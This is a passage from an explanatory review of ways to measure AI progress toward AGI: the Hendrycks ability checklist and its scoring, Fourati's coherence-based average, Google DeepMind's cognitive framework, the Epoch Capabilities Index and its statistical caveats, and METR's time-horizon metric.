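| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a phone number days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising objects, generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
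| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The *A Definition of AGI* website still gave scores for only these two models in August 2026, although OpenAI had released several newer ones. A current model would probably score higher. For example, GPT-5 failed a card-sorting test in which the player has to infer a rule from feedback and notice when it changes, but GPT-6 Astra later did very well on ARC-AGI-3, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is related. The card-sorting test is worth only one point, though, so even a large improvement in that skill would hardly change the total.

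### Pass marks and zeros

The definition is a list of tasks, and testers can use whatever good tests exist at the time. Some tasks have a fixed pass mark. For example, to earn a point in physics, a model needs the top grade in two Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. A model gets full marks for science if it passes two of the three sciences, even if it fails biology.

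Many pass marks are all or nothing. To get the four points for not inventing facts, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a test called SimpleQA, without searching the internet. A model that gives false answers to 6% of them gets no more credit than one that gives false answers to 60%. To get the two points for visual reasoning, a model must score above 80% on each of five tests, one of which is reading clocks. A model that scores 95% on the other four and 79% on the clocks gets neither point.

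A score of zero on the checklist can mean different things. GPT-4 got zero for vision and hearing because the version tested could not take in images or sound. GPT-5's zero for visual reasoning shows only that it did not pass all the tests. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is more informative, because neither model had any appreciable ability to keep new information between sessions. To test this, an examiner gives the model a phone number, a story or a set of faces, and asks about it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

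Other tasks come only with examples, and testers have to judge whether the model can do the task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different totals. They argue that a broad description of a task will stay useful for longer than a fixed set of questions, which seldom covers the whole task. But broad descriptions also make the scores less reliable, since two careful testers may disagree about what counts as natural conversation or a well-drawn elephant.

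Most people wouldn't score 100% either, because full marks for finding the rules behind patterns require a result at or above the 90th percentile of a human population. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not an ordinary university graduate.

### Equal weights

People's scores on tests of reasoning about new problems predict their scores on many other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this pattern may not hold for machines, so they gave all ten abilities the same weight. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

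Even with equal weights, the total depends on how finely one divides the list of abilities. The checklist counts knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as three separate abilities, though all three depend heavily on what a system learned from text. Together they account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If one averaged them into a single ability with the same weight as each of the other seven, GPT-5's total would fall to 47%, below the halfway mark, and GPT-4's to 19%. The gap between the models would hardly change.

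Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, presented the framework as evidence that AI was already halfway to AGI and that the rest would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that an AI will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

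But the points do not represent equal amounts of progress. GPT-5 gained six points in mathematics over GPT-4 and none in memory storage, so progress on one ability is little help in predicting when the other will improve. The score also doesn't measure how much work the remaining 43 points will take.

### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Adding up the points lets a system make up for any weakness with a strength elsewhere. A system with half marks on all ten abilities scores 50%, and so does one with full marks on five and nothing on the rest. The second system might be an excellent mathematician that can't see, hear or remember anything. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with 90% on their total but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

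Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that penalises uneven abilities. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, the *generalised mean* with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which BLEU also uses and which is zero if any score is zero. Lower values of p give the weakest abilities even more influence. Because no single p is obviously right, Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

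| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half marks on all ten abilities | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Full marks on five, zero on five | 50% | 0% | about 12% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

The total for GPT-5 is 58% here because Fourati used an earlier version of the scores.

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with 0.0001% to keep the calculation from breaking down. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to 39% and its final score from 24% to about 36%. Leaving the zero in place would reduce the final score only slightly, to about 22%.

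The score is also very sensitive to the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage but is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, while Fourati's score would rise from 24% to about 55%. Memory may well be important enough to justify such a large increase, but the formula would also magnify measurement errors. If a model scored zero on an ability because it narrowly missed every pass mark, the ordinary average would understate its ability by a few points, while Fourati's score could understate it by dozens.

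The score also depends on how finely one divides the list. When Fourati applied a geometric mean within the abilities, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, mostly because of the single point for card sorting. Its auditory processing score fell from 60% to nearly zero, partly because GPT-5 failed the tests of rhythm and musical judgment. A brilliant person with no ear for music would also have a serious gap in general intelligence by this standard.

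Fourati supports the method by noting that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to the method's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities have no common unit. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 had passed 90% by July 2026, but that alone does not show that the model had 90% of human abilities. Fourati's example of the two systems with 50% is more convincing. It shows that a total leaves out something important, though not which other average should replace it.

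### Whether human tests work on machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people. Its support comes from correlations among human test scores, and psychologists have checked the tests on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that this evidence can't show whether an adapted test measures the same property in a machine. The theory may be well supported, but adapting the tests and choosing the weights were decisions separate from the theory.

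A working memory task, for example, can place different demands on a person and a language model even when both give the right answer. A person who hears a list of words and repeats them in alphabetical order has to hold the words in mind while sorting them. A language model can refer back to the list in its input at every step. In people, limited working memory also tends to hold back reasoning. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and none for reasoning, so even allowing for the strict pass marks, the human relationship between the two is a poor guide to this model.

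A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a few tests because human abilities vary together. A machine that passes the same tests may fail at almost anything else, which is a serious objection to using a short IQ test on a machine. A long checklist is less vulnerable to this objection because it tests each ability directly. Researchers have found that models' scores also correlate with one another, but the evidence for this has to come from testing machines, because Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory describes human abilities.

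The theory therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the list covers many human mental abilities than to the claim that the tests are valid for machines. Users can infer from a zero for memory storage that the model won't remember them next week, whatever the cause. A score of seven out of ten for reasoning is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its answers in a way that fails on other problems.

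### Contamination and workarounds

Companies can raise their scores by training on material identical or very similar to the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase the questions or use similar ones, and they keep their own two sets of pattern puzzles private. But many of the other tests are public, and their fixed pass marks give developers clear targets.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for lacking another. A model that can't store new memories may get by with a very large *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. For example, an assistant can reread a whole project every time it answers a question. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it won't work for tasks that build up weeks of material. Similarly, internet search can hide that a model recalls facts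 unreliably on its own.

Many tests therefore ban external tools. The ban helps show which abilities a system lacks, but it can make a product look less useful than it is. What counts as external may also be unclear. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to the next conversation. One tester might treat the notes as part of the system and give it points for memory storage, while another might treat them as a workaround and give it none. The dispute over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 raised a similar question.

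### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes another list of ten human abilities, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly. The Google DeepMind team behind it included Shane Legg, co-author of the universal intelligence formula. They say that earlier proposals did not cover the full breadth of human thinking or compare machines with people carefully enough.

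Eight of the ten abilities are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, such as recognising when it is unsure. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic ones.

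| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts | A separate ability | Part of memory |
| Understanding other people | Mainly theory of mind, worth 2 points | A separate ability |
| Attention and metacognition | Not separate abilities | Two separate abilities |
| Speed | One of the ten abilities | Measured separately, as it also depends on hardware |
| Tools | Banned in many tests | Built-in tools allowed, with the same tools for people |
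| Human standard | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education |
| Result | Ten scores and a total | A profile with no total |

The framework would have people and machines take the same tests under the same conditions, then report what percentage of the people a system outperforms on each ability. The tests should be private, and an independent party should check them and the results. This would give the scores a clearer meaning than pass marks chosen by the authors.

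Burnell and colleagues report a profile rather than a total, so they don't have to choose weights or an average, but the profile still needs careful interpretation. A system above the human median on all ten abilities would beat half the people on each, though not the same half every time. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities vary together, so the real share would be larger, but such a system would still be more consistently capable than a typical person.

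Allowing built-in tools can also keep a test from measuring the intended ability. If a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge, its score reflects how well it can search rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues admit that judging the whole system is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They leave testers to decide whether to allow tools in each test.

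The framework has not yet produced scores for any real model. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems and report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, it invited outside researchers to build the missing tests through a competition on Kaggle, a data science website (Burnell and Kelly, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026).

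## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores from dozens of benchmarks, in subjects from school mathematics to programming, into one number. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces it, tracks AI progress and mostly uses existing benchmarks, whereas the two checklists of human abilities depend on tests that someone still has to run or, in Google DeepMind's case, invent. Epoch doesn't start from a definition of intelligence, but chooses the number that best accounts for the model's benchmark scores.

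Averaging the scores would be simpler but misleading, because no model has taken every test. A weak model tested only on easy benchmarks could have a higher average than a strong model tested on hard ones. Benchmarks also become saturated, often within one to three years, as the best models approach 100%, while most models score near zero on very hard benchmarks.

### How the index is computed

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, links them to the model's expected score:

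score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams.

Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, so the method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model P scores 73% on it, which corresponds to a capability of 1. Model Q scores 88%, so its capability is 2. Q also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, which therefore has a difficulty of 3. Model R has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. R is 2 points ahead of P, and they can be compared because Q took both benchmarks.

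Real scores don't fit together exactly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version calculates a range of plausible values for each model and allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

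The curve also shows that the same gain in capability raises a score less as a benchmark saturates. At a slope of 1, a model that improves from 0 to 1 above a benchmark's difficulty goes from 50% to 73%. A model that improves from 4 to 5 above it goes from 98.2% to 99.3%, a gain so small that a few unlucky answers could hide it.

Epoch compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the published scale, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine learning tasks. The figures for 160 and 165 are calculated from the rounded slopes.

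| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |

ARC-AGI is much better at separating a model that scores 145 on the index from one that scores 150, while WeirdML is better at separating 160 from 165. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, describes the trade-off in writing a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Questions of about equal difficulty make it precise within a narrow range, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wide range but leave few for each level. Combining benchmarks lets the index cover a wide range without relying on any one of them.

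### What the numbers mean

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes two models' scores by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places the other models relative to them.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra gave that model 167 in September 2026. GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4 and 17 below Astra. These differences have a definite meaning only for a particular benchmark, where a lead of d points multiplies a model's odds of success (its expected right answers per wrong one) by e^(α × d). A 10-point lead multiplies these odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML.

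According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that the logistic curve is the right shape. A different curve would keep the models in roughly the same order but change the distances between them.

Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so new data can change a model's score even if nobody has retested the model. The table compares the December 2025 edition with Epoch AI's 2026 edition. The ranges in brackets are uncertainty intervals.

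| Model | Edition to December 2025 | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 (65.6–100.6) | 96.0 (85.6–103.4) |
| GPT-4 | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| o1 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| GPT-5 | 150 (set by convention) | 150 (set by convention) |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0–157.0) | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5–158.4) | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) |

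The score of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, changed by 4.5 points. The other models' scores changed by at most 1.3 points, but that was enough for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to swap ranks. Epoch also replaced its earlier fitting method at some point, so new data may not be the only reason for the changes.

Small leads on the index therefore mean little. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that models typically kept it for about seven weeks. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the later edition, their scores are 162.5 and 161.7, with 90% intervals of 159.3–165.8 and 159.0–164.9. These intervals overlap too much to tell which model is more capable. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, however, is far larger than the uncertainty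 in either score.

The index's long-term trends are more reliable than its ranking of the top models, but changes in the rate of progress are harder to establish. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Its December 2025 analysis found that growth had sped up by 90% in April 2024. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting such changes on artificial data with steady progress, it falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and then looking for other evidence. Data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task models can complete, also show a speed-up in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

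### How well one number describes a model

The formula uses a single number to represent what a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture this, but they assumed it could for simplicity, to find out whether the results would still be useful.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual scores (R² = 0.81). On those with more than 25 scores, the average was 71%. But the index was calculated from these same scores, so the figures show how well one number summarises known results, not how well it would predict results on a new test.

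Comparing the index with METR's measurements is a better check. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to estimate how capability relates to the logarithm of METR's measure, and kept the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75 on its own, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This is good evidence of convergent validity, though METR's test also consists of tasks for AI models and is not an independent record of useful work. The current index includes METR's results, so repeating the comparison would be partly circular.

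A single score can hide large differences between skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A specialised model that is excellent in its own field but poor elsewhere also gets a low score.

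Even a general model's ECI score is little help for judging a skill that the benchmarks hardly cover. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch adds 34 benchmarks to calculate a separate Cyber ECI.

Two models with nearly the same index score can also perform very differently on a new kind of test. In Epoch's later edition, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are not part of the index, Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol. The official harness probably accounts for part of that gap, but no one could have predicted the gap from the half-point difference in their index scores.

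### Is there a general factor?

A single score works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

The psychologists' factor *g*, or general intelligence, comes from a similar pattern in people's test scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that the term describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. By that definition, a machine could have many skills without having general intelligence. Krakauer treats 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as if they were people taking 14 tests, and looks for a common factor in their scores.

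Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies *principal component analysis* to the data behind the index. This method finds a weighted sum of the benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then another sum that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation. Every listed benchmark had a positive weight in it, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model can score highly on this component only by doing fairly well across the benchmarks.

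The next component was barely larger than one would expect from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak in vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

Before the analysis, Epoch estimated each of the many missing scores from the five most similar cases in the data. This is reasonable, but it may have made the scores look more consistent than they would if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

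Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023, one by Burnell and others that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can't discover an ability that none of the tests require. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and a set that suits people may not suit machines.

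### Prediction and explanation

A factor can predict scores without explaining why models earn them. For example, shoe size is a good predictor of vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but having bigger feet doesn't cause a child to know more words.

A model's release date may work like a child's age. Suppose that average scores in mathematics and programming both rise by 10 points a year, and that within each year's models the two skills vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. Within one year, the correlation between them is zero. If one combines models from five consecutive years, the yearly averages have a variance of 200 and the variation within each year adds 25, so the correlation is

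200 / (200 + 25) ≈ 0.89

Epoch warns that benchmarks in its data tend to correlate more strongly when they cover a wide range of model release dates. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. The median correlation of 0.73 therefore doesn't show how closely skills are linked among models of the same generation.

Model size is another possible cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis posted online in February 2026, examines two ways of estimating capabilities from benchmark scores. Social scientists use factor analysis, which allows for measurement error but ignores model size, while computer scientists use scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size but ignore measurement error. Kearns argues that both methods can produce a general "capability" that mostly reflects model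 size.

Kearns proposes a *structured capabilities model* that combines them, in which size influences several separate capabilities, and these influence the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. The thesis compares all three methods using Open LLM Leaderboard results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. Kearns reports three main findings.

- Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for size, and the combined model removed it.
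- The combined model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis according to measures that penalise unnecessary complexity.
- It predicted scores on tasks left out of the calculation more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

Prediction on unseen tasks is the strongest of these results, because fitting the known scores more closely isn't enough to improve it. But the thesis uses one leaderboard and favours its author's own method. It also doesn't show that the ECI is a measure of size. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so training methods matter as well. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies a related form of factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard to separate real differences from noise in the rankings.

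The general factor may still be real in a practical sense even if it only reflects size or better training, because large models may well be better at nearly everything. But the correlations can't show whether improving a model at one task makes it better at unrelated ones.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so anything that improves it improves performance on all of them. Under the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

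The difference matters for tasks that nobody has tested. A rise in the index is evidence that a model has improved at those too if the deep explanation is right, but if the contingent one is right, the model may have improved only where its developer made an effort. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on programming without its models becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contained.

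### Which errors cancel out

Anyone who combines many benchmarks hopes that their errors will cancel out. Suppose each benchmark misjudges a model's capability by an independent error with standard deviation e, and they all share a further error with standard deviation s. If one averages n benchmarks, the error of the result has a standard deviation of

√(s² + e² / n)

If e is 4 index points and s is 2, this gives 2.8 points for four benchmarks and 2.2 for sixteen. Adding more benchmarks never brings it below 2. The ECI is not a plain average, but it too reduces errors that differ between benchmarks and keeps errors they share.

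Badly worded questions do little harm if they lower every model's score on a benchmark. The calculation can then treat the benchmark as harder than it really is, which leaves the models' estimated capabilities almost unchanged.

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how common some weaknesses are. The researchers began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model picked out 522. A team of 29 experts then read those 522, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered the same questions about each.

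| Finding | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Scored answers at least partly by exact matching | 81.3% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used only tasks from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the definitions the articles gave, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. When two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

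An index can make up for a missing significance test, since it combines many noisy results and calculates an interval. It helps less when tasks are unlike real work, because most of the benchmarks share that fault. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that pupils take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score won't show how it copes with awkward ones. The ECI includes a set of mock AIME exams. If other mathematics benchmarks also use convenient numbers, adding more of them won't correct the error.

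### Broken questions

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks. Epoch runs 13 of them itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as GSM8K, it relies on scores that developers reported for their own models.

FrontierMath, one of the tests Epoch runs, consists of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in the original version's Tiers 1 to 3, and in 40% of those in Tier 4, the hardest group. An Epoch post, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, announced a corrected version in 2026. Where a model has taken both versions, the index uses only the new score. For models that have taken only the old one, Epoch rescales the result so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. With 43% of the problems faulty, a model that got 40% right on the old Tiers 1 to 3 would get

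40 / (100 − 43) ≈ 70%

This correction makes sense if no model receives credit on the faulty problems, but it would give too high a score to a model that happened to match a wrong answer in the key. It also requires someone to find the errors, and FrontierMath had been in use for more than a year when Epoch published the corrected version.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix issues in real programs and automatic tests check the results. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. These 138 were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit found faults in about 16% of all the problems. The share is probably lower among problems that models usually solve, since tests that reject correct solutions make failures more likely.

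The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes the faulty tests more harmful, because a capable model that writes its own correct solution may fail them, while a model that has memorized the original programmer's solution passes. The score then partly measures memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability, but Epoch's list still includes it. OpenAI later judged that about 30% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor that is not in the index, were broken.

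Broken questions mostly differ between benchmarks, so their effects partly cancel out when Epoch combines the results. They affect the strongest models most. These models score close to 100% on older tests, which therefore provide little information about them, so their index values depend on a few hard benchmarks, where mistakes in the questions are also harder to find. Ho and colleagues also point out that few models do well on the newest benchmarks at first, which makes the difficulty of these benchmarks hard to estimate, and the method probably overestimates it.

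### Scores that developers can influence

Errors from contamination are less likely to cancel out than errors from broken questions. A company that trains a model on material resembling one public benchmark may well do the same for others, and every inflated score raises the model's index value. Epoch acknowledges that it may overestimate some models for this reason. It sees some evidence that developers of openly available models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index makes these models look closer to the leading commercial models than they are.

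Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It reported that some developers had privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best variant's score. That score is partly luck, as in the example of choosing the best of 100 translation systems. The operators replied that any developer could submit more models, and that it wasn't unfair to the others if one did. That answers the complaint about unequal access, but it doesn't remove the bias from publishing only the highest of several noisy scores.

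The ECI can't use Chatbot Arena's ratings directly because it uses only scores that run from 0 to 100%. Selective reporting could still affect the 14 benchmarks for which Epoch uses developers' own figures. Epoch tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results even when they are unfavorable to the developer.

When Epoch has tested a model at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, it enters the highest score for each benchmark because it wants to measure what the model can do at its best. More reasoning often improves the answers, so much of the gain from using the highest score will be real. But if four settings were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 percentage points, the highest would be about 3 points too high on average, an advantage that a model tested at only one setting would not have.

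### Choosing the benchmarks

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These are reasonable criteria, but researchers tend to notice a new benchmark when leading models do badly on it, so the available tests are not a random sample of intellectual work. Ho and colleagues say their selection was probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

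The number of benchmarks in an area also affects the area's weight. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double the influence of its questions. Ho and colleagues suggest avoiding this by fitting the statistical model to individual questions instead of average scores, but many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. They also point out that users can give more weight to the benchmarks that matter to them. A hospital and a software company that did this could get different rankings of the same models, each right for its own purposes.

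## METR's time horizon: ability measured in human working time

A ten-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to anyone who doesn't know the benchmarks behind it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) expresses ability in a more familiar unit, the time people need for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

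A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its estimates, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

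### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

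Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in two hours and another in eight counts as four hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

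success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the one used for Epoch's index, but Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time.

In December 2025, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, so (289/27)^β must equal 4, which gives

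β = ln 4 / ln (289/27) ≈ 0.585

The whole curve follows from these two numbers.

| Human time for the task | Expected success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Each doubling of a task's length reduces the number of successes per failure by about a third. The success rate falls gradually, with no sudden drop at 289 minutes. Opus 4.5 should fail some one-minute tasks and complete more than a quarter of those that take a person 24 hours.

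### Half the time

A horizon of almost five hours means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a person that long. If it is given half a day's work, somebody has to check everything it produces. For a user who needs 80% reliability, the horizon is 27 minutes. At 99%, the same curve gives about seven seconds.

METR replies that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR also points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

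This defends the trend well, but it doesn't help someone decide what to delegate today. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon. If both double every 207 days, 80% reliability on five-hour tasks will come almost two years after 50% reliability. If they double every four months, the delay is about 14 months.

Retrying a failed task doesn't always help. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks belonged to which group could rely on the model far more than the 50% figure suggests, but the horizon doesn't provide that information.

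The gap between the two horizons may be partly a product of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changes the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon then almost doubles, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallow, so it also falls slowly across long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, so better results produce a lower headline score. Other reasonable curves reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

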